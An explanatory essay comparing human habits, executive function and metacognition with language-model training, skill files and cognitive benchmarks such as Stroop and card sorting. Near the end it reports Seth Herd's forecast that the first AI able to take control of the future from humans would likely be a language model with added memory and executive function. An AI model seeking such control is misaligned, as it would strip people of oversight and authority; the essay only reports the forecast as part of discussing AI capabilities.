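Learning from stored values is called model-free, because it needs no model of what leads to what, and planning is called model-based. Daw, Niv and Dayan matched habits to the model-free method and goal-directed choice to the model-based one.

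A planner has to search through possible sequences of actions, and its errors add up with each step. Stored values need no search, but they take more experience to learn. For example, suppose the rat must press the lever and then go to a food tray, with γ at 1. The first pellet raises the value of being at the tray to 0.1 but leaves the value of being at the lever at 0. The lever's value rises only on the second trial, to 0.01.

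Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain uses whichever method is less uncertain. In their simulations, planning was less uncertain at first. With more training, stored values became the more reliable guide for the lever press, while planning remained better for the step closest to the food. These results match the rats' behaviour, but *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) says that much more research is still needed on how the brain chooses between the methods.

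### What dopamine signals

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired when the monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and they briefly stopped firing if the juice did not come. The prediction error δ follows the same pattern, so many neuroscientists concluded that dopamine carries it to the striatum.

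Later findings complicate this account. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, expected brain activity in part of the human striatum to reflect only model-free learning, but found that it also reflected planning. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) describes another dopamine signal that depends on how unexpected an action was and strengthens repeated actions whether or not they earn a reward. Dopamine therefore does more than the single reward score that developers use to train a model.

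### Reinforcement learning during training

In *Real AGI*, Seth Herd pairs dopamine-based learning with reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback during deployment. Developers already use reinforcement learning, but mostly before release. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times and the software scores each attempt relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / spread of the group's rewards

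If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each failure has one of about −0.6. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. The group average serves as the expected reward, much as V does in the prediction error.

This kind of practice can have large effects. In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a model with three billion weights on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating food and putting it away. The model completed 15.2% of the chores before this training and 79.9% after it.

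### Distilling reasoning into direct answers

A child who has worked out 3 + 4 on their fingers many times eventually just knows the answer. Developers can produce a similar change in a model through distillation, which means training a model on outputs from another model or from itself. To replace slow reasoning with direct answers, they let a model reason in writing, delete the reasoning and train the model on the answers alone.

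In 2024 researchers tried this with the model Llama 2 70B. One task was to join the last letters of some words, so that "Edgar Bob" becomes "rb". The model got 30.0% right when it answered directly and 44.5% when it first rephrased the question. The researchers then trained it on answers it had reached by rephrasing, keeping only those that won a majority vote among repeated attempts. After this training, it got 98.0% right when answering directly. Training without the majority vote gave 87.5%. The method worked poorly for school mathematics problems, which need a different kind of reasoning.

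Models have since become better at answering without written reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) measured this ability with a 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of just over three minutes, and it had doubled about every 373 days (with an uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days). With written reasoning, the horizon had doubled about twice as fast. A forecaster should therefore not expect models to do long tasks "by habit" soon just because they can do them with written reasoning.

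A less ambitious aim is to shorten the reasoning. *CRISP* (2026) describes a model with eight billion weights whose score on a mathematics test rose from 71.3 to 82.1 after it learned to reason more briefly. The paper offers a simple explanation. If each token has a probability p of introducing an error that ruins the answer, the chance that L tokens are all sound is:

(1 − p)ᴸ

If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing an error, the chance of making none is 27% over 13,000 tokens and 52% over half as many. Shorter reasoning can therefore help, but not if it leaves out steps the model needs, such as self-corrections, which this calculation assumes never happen. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports failed attempts to train models on shortened reasoning, and suggests that the shortening may have removed useful self-corrections. *Compress-Distill*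 (2026) found that models learned to answer more accurately from full reasoning than from compressed versions in every combination tested.

### Chunking and rule compilation

Soar and ACT-R, the cognitive architectures described earlier, turn reasoning into quick responses while they work. Soar does this through chunking, which is different from the grouping of digits in human working memory. Suppose Soar can't decide whether to keep chopping an onion or attend to a boiling pot:

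1. It reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it.
2. It works out, over several steps, that the pot is more urgent.
3. It traces which facts led to that conclusion.
4. It writes a new rule with those facts as the condition and the conclusion as the action.

The next time a pot boils over, the new rule applies at once and Soar does not reach an impasse. But Milind Tambe and colleagues (1990) found that some learned rules took so long to check against working memory that they slowed the system down.

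ACT-R combines two rules that it often uses one after the other. To add 3 and 4, one rule retrieves the fact that the sum is 7 and another writes it down. Rule compilation replaces them with a single rule: IF the goal is to add 3 and 4, THEN write 7. The new rule starts with a low utility U, and the program adjusts it after each reward R:

U ← U + α(R − U)

This is the prediction-error update without the term for a later situation. The compiled rule takes over gradually, much as people improve with practice. Niels Taatgen and Frank Lee (2003) used rule compilation to model people learning a simulated air traffic control task. Their model first followed stored instructions step by step, then slowly turned them into rules.

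A language model agent can also begin with written instructions, but following them doesn't change its weights, so it follows them the same way every time.

### Skill files and saved code

Agents can keep such instructions in skill files, which may also include scripts and reference material. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main coding agents use these files. At the start of each session, the software puts only the name and a short description of each skill into the context window. If the model decides that a skill applies, it loads the full instructions.

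Li and colleagues tested skill files on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of model and agent software. The files raised every combination's success rate, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7. Short files worked better than exhaustive ones, which raised success by only 0.7 points. On 13 tasks the files made results worse, for example by prescribing a more elaborate method than the task needed.

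Skills can help newer models with physical tasks too. In *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026), skills raised the success rate by 52 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20 for Claude Opus 5 and 19 for Kimi K3. With skills, all three models succeeded 62–64% of the time, so GPT-5.6 Sol's rate without them must have been 10–12%.

Li and colleagues also had three combinations write their own skills before each task, and success was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never found the files it had written, and sometimes the files contained errors stated with confidence. Because the agents wrote the skills before doing the work, this result does not show that they can't learn from practice. *ContinualSkillBench*, in which agents write skills after each task, found that working through tasks in order usually helped.

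Agents also have to use the files. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai et al., 2026) examined 3.35 million real agent runs and found that only 3.2% loaded a skill and then continued working. Many of the other runs may not have needed one, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents missed a useful skill.

An agent can also save a procedure as code. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game *Minecraft*, wrote small programs for tasks such as fighting a zombie and reused them later. Saved code is more like a habit than written instructions are, because the model doesn't have to work out each step again. It can also be as inflexible as a habit. A script that orders satay sauce every Friday will keep ordering it after the restaurant takes satay off the menu, unless somebody changes it.

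### Moving skills into the weights

Some developers train a model on skill files so that it no longer has to read them. Lu and colleagues began training with all the files in the context window. They regularly tested whether each file still helped, and removed files until none were left. Their smaller model then completed 87.9% of the ALFWorld chores without any files, compared with 82.4% for a model that had skill text in its prompt. When the models had seven billion weights, the two methods tied at about 90%.

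Training on skills can also make a model less likely to look things up. Liu and colleagues tested a model with eight billion weights on tasks that called for private or specialised information from a skill file. Before this training, the model tried to load a skill in 50.0% of the tasks. After training only on examples with the skill files removed, it did so in 13.2%. Mixing in examples that still used skill files brought the rate back up to 52.6%. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes another side effect, in which a trained model refers to guidance that is no longer in its context window.

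The closest parallel to devaluation comes from *Prior-as-Skill* (2026), which trained a model to remember the usual order of events in a series of images. The model could then answer questions from fewer images, but it became less accurate when the images contradicted the usual order. Larger gains with fewer images came with larger losses on contradictory ones. This shows that knowledge in a model's weights can keep influencing its answers despite contrary evidence in the context window, much as a habit persists after the reason for it has gone. The experiment wasn't a true devaluation test, however, because no reward lost its value.

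### What this implies for improvement on the job

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Herd argues that nearly all work benefits from learning on the job, including data entry, where workers come to recognise common mistakes. He compares training a model on new examples to human skill learning. The table compares human habits with the AI methods described above:

| Method | Does it learn from its own work after deployment? | Can it act without rereading or reasoning? | What happens when the goal changes? |
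|---|---|---|---|
| Human habit | Yes | Yes | The habit can persist until the person relearns |
| Reinforcement learning or distillation before release | No | Yes, for some tasks | New instructions usually work but can conflict with the weights |
| Chunking or rule compilation | Yes | Yes | Old rules can persist until better ones replace them |
| Skill file | Only if someone, or the agent, updates it | No | An edit takes effect when the agent next loads the file |

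An agent's lack of habits does not by itself rule out skilled work. People need automatic skills partly because their working memory is small. A driver who had to think about every pedal would have little attention left for the road. An agent can keep a long procedure in its context window and still have room for the task, so without habits it mainly needs more time and computing. The typical skill file in Li and colleagues' survey has about 1,200 tokens. According to *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026), the full text stays in the prompt at every step, so a 50-step task would include it 50 times, or 60,000 tokens.

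Skill files are also easier to share than habits. A person who learns a better way to handle a difficult invoice has to teach each colleague, who then has to practise, but a company can copy an improved file to a thousand agents overnight.

An agent's notes and other files are less useful for skills that people can't put into words. Developers can train a model on such skills if they have enough examples, and the next release then benefits every customer. But they are unlikely to train a general model to deal with one company's clients. Forecasters should therefore be most cautious about predicting on-the-job improvement in skills that are both hard to describe and specific to one workplace.

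An employee tends to improve steadily with practice, while an agent with fixed weights improves when someone updates its files or installs a new model. A forecaster who measures an agent only between updates will see little learning, and one who compares it before and after a new release may mistake the effects of better general training for learning on the job.

This pattern could change if companies trained separate weights for each workplace. *Skill-to-LoRA* already gives each skill its own small set of weights, which the software loads when the agent needs that skill. It trains them using low-rank adaptation, which limits catastrophic forgetting. But the training uses synthetic demonstrations prepared in advance, so someone would still have to turn each day's work into good training examples.

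## Executive function and the control of long tasks

A driver who has just moved house needs executive function to override the habit of turning towards the old address. Early language model agents had little control of this kind, so a person or a script had to break up their tasks and check their work. Training has since taught models to do much of this themselves. The best models now match people on a text version of card sorting, a classic test of executive function. But in a 2026 test, an agent running GPT-5.5 kept calling tools that had stopped working, until it was given a short instruction to switch after a failure.

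### Related but separable abilities

Executive function includes monitoring as well as planning, inhibition and task switching. Monitoring means checking how the work is going and noticing errors, as a cook does when tasting a sauce before serving it.

Akira Miyake, Naomi Friedman and colleagues (2000) studied whether executive function is one ability or several. A single test can't settle this, because a test of inhibition may also depend on reading or eyesight. They therefore gave 137 students nine simple tests, three each for switching, inhibition and updating (replacing old items in working memory with new ones), and estimated what the three tests of each ability had in common and how strongly the abilities were related.

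The correlations between the three abilities were between 0.42 and 0.63, compared with the values near 1 expected from a single ability and near 0 expected from unrelated ones. People who switch tasks well tend to be good at inhibition too, but there are many exceptions. Harder tests also differed in which ability they drew on. Card sorting depended mainly on switching, while the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that psychologists often use to test planning, depended mainly on inhibition. A forecaster who claims that AI lacks executive function should therefore say which part it lacks.

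### How a goal steers behaviour

Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen (2001) proposed that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, keeps the current goal active and strengthens the pathways that serve it. Their main example was the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. They are slower and make more mistakes when the word GREEN appears in red ink, because they have practised reading far more than naming colours.

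Suppose a person sees the word "green" printed in red ink. The reading pathway supports "green" with a strength of 3, and the colour pathway supports "red" with a strength of 2. Without a goal, the person says "green". The goal of naming the ink adds 2 to the colour pathway, so the person says "red", which now leads by 4 to 3. If brain damage reduces that boost to 0.5, "green" leads by 3 to 2.5 and the person says "green" again. The person can still see red and knows the word for it, but the goal strengthens the colour pathway too little to override reading.

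*How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025) objects that earlier computer models reproduced the effect by adjusting pathway strengths, without explaining how the interference arises. But their account does usefully predict that when goals are weak, the strongest response should win, whether that is an old habit or a reaction to something nearby.

### Perseveration and distraction after frontal damage

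Patients with frontal damage show both problems. Brenda Milner, who also tested H.M., studied people before and after surgeons removed part of a frontal lobe to treat epilepsy. In 1963 she reported their results on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which works as follows:

1. The patient places each card under one of four sample cards, which differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols.
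2. The examiner says only "right" or "wrong", so the patient has to work out that the rule is, for example, to match colours.
3. After ten correct cards in a row, the examiner changes the rule without saying so.

Patients who had lost tissue from the upper, outer part of the frontal lobe often kept sorting by colour, though the examiner told them each time that they were wrong. Psychologists call this perseveration. Milner noticed that some patients could describe what the test required but did not act on it.

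François Lhermitte, a French neurologist, described an extreme form of distraction in 1983. When he put a jug and a glass in front of some patients with frontal damage, they poured themselves water, although he had not asked them to do anything.

### From human prompts to AutoGPT

*Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, which Seth Herd posted in 2023, argues that the user of an early chatbot acted as its executive function. The user had a goal, wrote a prompt, judged the answer and decided what to try next.

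That spring, programmers began to automate this work. AutoGPT, one of the best-known scripts, ran a language model in a loop:

1. The user entered a goal.
2. A fixed prompt asked the model to divide the goal into subgoals.
3. The model chose an action for the current subgoal, such as a web search.
4. The script called the model again to judge whether the subgoal was complete.
5. Depending on the answer, the script tried again or moved on.

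AutoGPT often got stuck in loops or lost track of its task. Herd compared this to the effects of damage to the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia, and expected simple remedies to help, such as asking the model whether its recent actions seemed repetitive or reminding it of its long-term goal.

The model's behaviour resembled that of the patients, but the cause was probably different. A model trained to continue text may treat a record of five failed searches as a pattern to continue. The loop also relied on the model's own judgement in step 4, so the script could make the model check its work but could not ensure that it checked well.

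### What moved into the weights

Herd wrote in 2023 that a language model alone could not stop to think before a decision, because it had to decide in a single pass through the network. This changed when developers trained models to reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first widely used model of this kind, o1, in September 2024.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had used reinforcement learning to train a base model on problems with checkable answers. This training favoured reasoning that caught mistakes. The model began to write longer solutions and go back over earlier steps, although DeepSeek had not shown it examples of this. Its score on a mathematics competition for high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

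| Job | Chatbot in early 2023 | AutoGPT | Agent trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the overall goal | User | User | User |
| Divide it into steps | User | Model, when the script asks | Model, when it sees a need |
| Check the results | User | Model, when the script asks | Model, while it works |
| Change the plan | User | Script retries or moves on | Model |
| Run tools and enforce limits | User | Script | Software around the model |

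A script is still there, but it makes fewer of the decisions. It runs the tools, enforces permissions and summarises the history when the context window fills up.

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group METR, found evidence that perseveration had become rarer when they sorted failed attempts at software and reasoning tasks by cause. An agent using a 2023 version of GPT-4 repeated an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 failures, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, so judging whether the work was finished was still a problem.

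### Stroop and flanker tests

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran text versions of 13 psychological tests on 54 open models and compared the results with published human data. Its Stroop test gives the model a word and a colour label and asks for the colour.

| Result | 54 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when word and colour agree | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| Correct when they conflict | 55.5% | 92.5% |
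| Gives the word instead of the colour when they conflict | 37.6% | 4.2% |

Model size made a large difference. In the nine models with at least 27 billion weights, conflict added only about four percentage points more errors than it did in people, and the difference could be due to chance. These nine also made no mistakes on a test that requires pressing a button for one colour and holding back for another, whereas people pressed wrongly 21% of the time. But only the people had to respond quickly, so the models' perfect score does not demonstrate stronger inhibition.

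In the flanker test, people respond to the middle letter in a row and ignore its neighbours. de Langis and colleagues found that when the neighbours called for a different response, models without written reasoning were right 40–60% of the time, compared with 93–96% for people. Reasoning helped a great deal. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason scored 91%, up from 47%, but it wrote hundreds of tokens on a problem that people solve in about half a second.

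Interference also varies among larger commercial models. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a sorting test in which some pairings contradict common associations between gender and careers. These pairings lowered Claude Sonnet 4's rate of following the task by 8.6 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 1.7, but hardly affected GPT-5. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) tested much smaller models, with one to two billion parameters, on words that the prompt had redefined. The words' usual meanings kept interfering, most strongly when the new meaning was arbitrary.

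### Card sorting

Older models failed the card-sorting test differently from Milner's patients. They rarely got stuck on an old rule because they had seldom learned it properly. When de Langis and colleagues gave eight models instructions adapted from the human test, the models sorted 12–41% of cards correctly, compared with 77% for healthy adults and about 33% for choosing one of the three rules at random. Only 2–9% of the models' responses followed the previous rule, compared with 12% for healthy adults.

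Reasoning helped less here than on the flanker test. Qwen3 8B got 47% right, or 53% with advice on strategy. In one case, right after feedback confirmed its rule, the model's reasoning included the possibility that the rule had changed, although the advice was to keep a rule that worked.

Newer models do much better. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) had already reported human-level card sorting in models that read images. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, alongside 11 young adults. The rule changed after five correct answers in a row, and the score for each rule was:

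score = 5 / guesses needed

A rule that took eight guesses would score 0.625, and an unfinished rule scored zero. People averaged 0.78 from memory and 0.84 when they could see their earlier moves, as the models always could. With text cards, the best models matched or exceeded the human range.

Weaker models still had trouble with pictures of cards. They made most of their errors after they had found the right rule, either by drifting away from it or by returning to a rule that the feedback had already excluded.

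### When a reliable tool stops working

In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) adapted card sorting to an agent's normal work. The agent had to arrange meetings using three groups of tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at a time. Over 90 turns, the working group could change after turns 15, 40 and 65. A failed call returned a failure message with no explanation, and the tools' descriptions stayed the same. Some runs left out the later changes so that Ye could separate the effect of a change from ordinary drift.

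In one condition, a group of tools that had never worked before became reliable after the second change. GPT-5.5 then completed 87% of turns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 66%, MiMo-V2.5 60% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 39%. GPT-5.5 did well mainly because it called both the working tools and the broken ones, so only a quarter of its calls went to the right group. The other models more often failed to call the working tools at all.

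Ye's main score multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent with shares of 0.5 and 0.25 scores 0.125, even if it completes every task. A low score can therefore mean wasted calls or failed work, and an employer would care much more about failed work.

Ye also separates perseveration from never settling. An agent that returns to an old tool is perseverating only if it had settled on that tool. Otherwise, it may still be exploring. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to commit to one group early and keep it, which worked well only if that group was the right one. Ye did not test people, so the results do not show whether an office worker would adapt faster.

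### The 2026 Kaggle contest

In March 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of AI. The contest covered five of the ten faculties that Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. In the announcement, which has the same title, Burnell and Kelly (2026) explain that these five most lacked good tests.

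Turn Bench, which the blogger zxsimon created with a partner, won the prize for executive functions. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes the benchmark's two sets of simple games, each with four variants. In the Farm Games, a player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The target changes partway through, so the player may have to abandon the farm. The Battle Games resemble a simplified Pokémon battle with three creatures on each side. Players must discover which creature beats which, and in some variants these matchups reverse during the game.

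Five people tried the games and found them easy. Some models failed through poor reasoning at the start, while others noticed the new target but did not change their strategy. Claude Haiku, for example, had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake", then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. Milner's patients showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did.

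Qwen3-30B made two opposite errors in one battle. It found a good match on its third turn but kept testing worse ones until about turn 13. When the strengths then reversed, it stopped exploring and stayed with a losing choice. zxsimon gives examples of failures but no scores, so the account is better evidence of how models fail than of how often they do.

In *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, Lothian describes another entry in the same track. This entry tests planning with staff rotas. Software calculates the best possible rota, and each model's answer gets a score out of 100.

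| Model | Small rotas | Medium rotas | Large rotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |
| Average of all models | 81.5 | 58.3 | 28.6 |

The largest rotas had 3,360 places to fill. The scores show where these models' own planning failed, but a manager would not fill in such a rota by hand either. An agent that can run code could use the same optimisation software that produced the correct answers.

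### Why famous tests may be in the training data

Psychologists have published card-sorting and Stroop studies for decades, and much of this work is online, so a model's training data may include the instructions, typical results and advice on how to do well. That would be a large advantage in card sorting, even if every card were new, because a model that recognises the test may predict that the rule will change. Milner's patients had to discover that it could.

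Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their published test materials may be in the models' training data, but they did not check. Ye's agents were less likely to recognise the test because it looked like ordinary scheduling. Ye searched two models' written reasoning for references to a test, benchmark or experiment, and found none in 35,095 passages from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 37 in 44,240 from MiMo-V2.5. The search can't rule out that the models recognised the test more often, because a model could do so without writing it down.

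DeepMind's answer is to keep the test questions private. The research group Epoch AI instead chose an obscure game, *Earthborne Rangers*, for a benchmark of long-term strategy. People take two to four hours to play the part the benchmark covers. The game is mostly text on cards, so a model is less likely to fail because it can't read a picture.

### Confidence and error detection

Metacognition is knowledge and monitoring of one's own thinking. It matters for long tasks because an agent that can't tell when it is likely to be wrong doesn't know when to check its work or ask for help.

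A common measure is how often a randomly chosen correct answer was given with higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random confidence scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. When Hou and colleagues asked their 54 models to state their confidence, the models averaged 0.57, compared with 0.71 for people. The models were also more confident than people on average, although they got fewer answers right.

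The models' internal signals were more informative than their written reports. Hou and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer before it wrote anything. For the 41 models with enough data, this measure scored 0.76, slightly above the human level. The problem was therefore mostly in turning the internal signal into a statement. Larger models did this better, and the nine largest were not clearly worse than people.

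zxsimon proposes using bets instead, because a model might state sensible confidence levels and still ignore them when it acts. The stakes set how sure a model must be for answering to pay off, as in the hallucination tests that penalise wrong answers, so its choices should reveal its confidence. Bets have problems of their own, however. Hou and colleagues let models choose a low or high wager on each answer, and 37 of the 54 always chose the same one. Gemma 3 27B was right 87% of the time and always bet low. When the researchers relabelled the wagers A and B and then swapped the labels, many models kept choosing the same letter. Their bets reflected a preference for a label more than their confidence.

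Two studies from 2025 tested whether models detect their mistakes after making them. In one, Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and models to guess what 20 hand-drawn sketches showed. Google's Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 right and got fewer than one. Afterwards it estimated that it had got more than 14 right, so doing the task had made its estimate less accurate.

Ken Tsui planted errors in the answers of 14 models that had not been specially trained to reason. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct when the same errors came from a user. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. The models could recognise the mistakes but did not check for them unprompted, which helps to explain why training that rewards self-correction made such a difference.

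### Do the scores predict success on long tasks?

Tests of executive function are an imperfect guide even for people. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three people with frontal injuries and IQs of 120 to 130. One scored average or better on 12 tests thought to be sensitive to frontal damage. But all three did poorly when they had to organise several simple tasks by themselves over 15 to 30 minutes, such as running errands in a shopping street while following a few rules. The standard tests had supplied the structure that these patients could not create for themselves. A benchmark that gives a model one clear question per turn may also supply structure that the model could not create for itself.

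The evidence for models is mostly indirect. Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between their combined test score and an average of 11 standard benchmarks, but across only ten models. They also found that one general factor explained 75% of the variation in benchmark scores across 156 models. A strong model tends to do well on most tests, so the correlation may be weak evidence about executive function in particular. Their hard card-sorting test correlated weakly (0.24) with a separate test of task switching, and that correlation could easily be due to chance.

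*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) reports the more encouraging result that scores on tests of executive function were more closely related to performance in interactive games than to performance on standard benchmarks. Games are closer to real work because they require a series of decisions, but they are usually much shorter and have clearer rules.

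Hou and colleagues tested whether knowing which tests psychologists group together helps predict a model's score on one test from its scores on the others. It did not reliably help, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. When they simulated scores that were grouped about as strongly as people's, the psychologists' grouping beat at least 95% of random ones in 97 of 100 simulations. Miyake's students had measurable abilities that linked different tests, but in these models a good Stroop score may be weak evidence of other kinds of control.

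None of these studies compares the scores with success on work that takes a person days. A forecaster can learn more from long tasks themselves, especially if researchers record why each attempt failed, as Kwa and colleagues did.

### Telling control from memory and perception

An agent that keeps calling a broken tool may have lost the record of earlier failures, misread the error message, or had the right information but failed to act on it. These are failures of memory, perception and control, and a final score does not distinguish them. Researchers can separate them by changing one condition at a time.

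Researchers can test for memory loss by keeping the full record in the context window. Ye did this, so the agents' failures did not come from deleted history. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson (2025) instead looked at when failures occurred. Their agents ran a simulated vending machine business for months of simulated time, and some runs collapsed into confusion or repetition. These collapses did not clearly coincide with the context window filling up, which suggests that lost text was not the main cause. A complete record doesn't rule out every memory problem, because models can confuse old and new values that are both in the context window.

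Researchers can test for a perception problem by providing the same information in another form. Haznitrama and colleagues had models search for tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes they knew to be empty. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw only pictures and 0.99 when it also received text. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret such gains as evidence that models struggle to manipulate information they already have. But the text contained the same facts as the picture, so a simpler explanation is that GPT-5 had trouble reading the picture. People's errors, by contrast, came mostly from forgetting, since their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves.

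When the best models made errors in these tests, they mostly reopened boxes known to be empty, which suggests a failure to keep track of the search. Weaker models more often named boxes that didn't exist, which suggests a failure to read the display or follow instructions.

Evidence for a control failure is strongest when an agent already has the facts it needs, but its behavior changes after an instruction that adds no new ones. Ye told agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. With that instruction, GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo-V2.5 barely improved, from 0.13 to 0.15, as did Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from 0.25 to 0.32.

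These weaknesses should affect a forecast differently. A developer can add two sentences to GPT-5.5's instructions in a minute, so its failure on this test is no reason to expect a long delay. The two weaker models may need further training or outside software that blocks a tool after it fails.

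## Whether missing faculties can be added to a language model

A short instruction fixed most of GPT-5.5's trouble with broken tools. In 2023 Seth Herd, who had spent 23 years in a laboratory that modelled brain function, argued that developers could add most of the missing human faculties in a similar way, with prompts, scripts and stored text. By June 2026 he thought he had been largely wrong about how fast this would happen and in what order. Some of his critics think the learning algorithm itself has to change, while others think copying the mind is a mistake.

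### Herd's 2023 proposal

Herd's *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* compares a language model to a person with excellent automatic language but no executive function, episodic memory or goals. Psychologists often call fast, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. Herd regarded GPT-4 as a better-than-human System 1 that lacked a System 2.

Herd based his design on ACT-R, a cognitive architecture in which production rules choose each next step. He replaced the rules with a language model and added memory, tools and senses. He expected no long delays, because a crude version of every part existed by April 2023. AutoGPT had a control loop and could search text files from its earlier steps. HuggingGPT let a model use image and audio software after being given between one and 40 examples of the right commands. Small companies could improve such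 scripts cheaply, since they didn't have to train a model.

Herd also wanted agents to recognise when a decision deserves more thought. A person who comes to a rickety bridge can stop, remember similar bridges, imagine what might go wrong and look more closely. Herd suggested a script that prompts the model to estimate each option's reward and risk, and keeps it gathering information until the estimates are good enough or time runs out.

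### How control and memory could strengthen each other

Herd expected the parts to be worth more together than separately. One of his examples is an agent that is trying to order a hairbrush. Suppose the shop's website rejects the order:

1. The script asks the model which part of the task went wrong.
2. The model answers that the form rejected the postcode.
3. The script searches the agent's records for rejected postcodes.
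4. The search returns a record of buying a kettle from a similar site, which accepted the postcode only without a space.
5. The model removes the space, the order goes through and the agent saves a record of what worked.

Without the first two steps, the agent would probably have searched for "order a hairbrush" and found earlier hairbrush purchases, which would not have helped. If it had instead failed to find a hairbrush in the shop, the same question would have led to a different search, perhaps one that found a record listing the item under another name. Control makes memory more useful by choosing the cue, and can then use what is retrieved to try a better plan.

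Suppose the agent picks the right cue with probability c, and a search with that cue returns a useful record with probability m. If it needs both to succeed:

P(success) = c × m

| c | m | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 64% |

Improving either part alone adds 15 percentage points, but improving both adds 39. A weak part can also limit the gain from improving the other. If c is only 0.1, the same formula gives a gain of 4 points when m rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

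One coding agent's results fit this picture, because it did better when it retrieved instructions only from the same family of tasks, even though its stored instructions hadn't changed. A direct test of Herd's claim would compare four versions of an agent: one with better control, one with better memory, one with both and one with neither. The claim holds if the gain from both is larger than the sum of the separate gains.

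### Herd's revisions

By spring 2025 Herd was puzzled that agents made so little use of the available memory systems. He concluded in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that the agents were not competent enough to direct their own memory. Developers still decided what an agent should learn, and often trained it by hand for one task. In the formula, c was too low for a better m to help much.

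He still thought memory needed no breakthrough, because developers could summarise the context, retrieve records or fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples). He also wrote that a newer training method had "all but eliminated" catastrophic forgetting in fine-tuning. That was too optimistic as a general claim, since each new update in the SEAL experiments later that year still damaged earlier learning.

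In *My research agenda and work* (June 2026), Herd called his early work on adding faculties with scripts "largely wrong about speed and ordering", because AutoGPT and similar systems did not quickly become useful. He wrote that he had been right that step-by-step reasoning would be an important next step. He added that notes were only now becoming useful in coding agents, and that software for managing plans and long-term goals was just getting started.

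Herd kept the main part of his forecast. He gave a wide probability range, 50–90%, that the first AI able to take control of the future from humans would be a language model with added faculties, mainly lasting memory, executive function and metacognition. He said Steven Byrnes's brain-like AI could overtake this approach.

### Byrnes's different learning algorithm

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks that adding parts to a language model is a workaround for having the wrong kind of learning algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he offers the human brain as proof that a better one exists:

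1. People invented farming, science and rockets, although evolution could not have prepared the brain for any of these in particular.
2. The genome is small, so it can't contain a separate design for each ability.
3. The cortex repeats roughly the same structure about 100 million times and learns most of what it knows.
4. There must therefore be a fairly simple learning algorithm that can work out almost anything, and nobody has discovered it yet.

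The third step can be disputed, because different areas of the cortex have different connections and may start with more built-in structure than Byrnes allows. Even if all four steps are correct, they show only that such an algorithm exists, and a language model might still be able to do the same work by other means.

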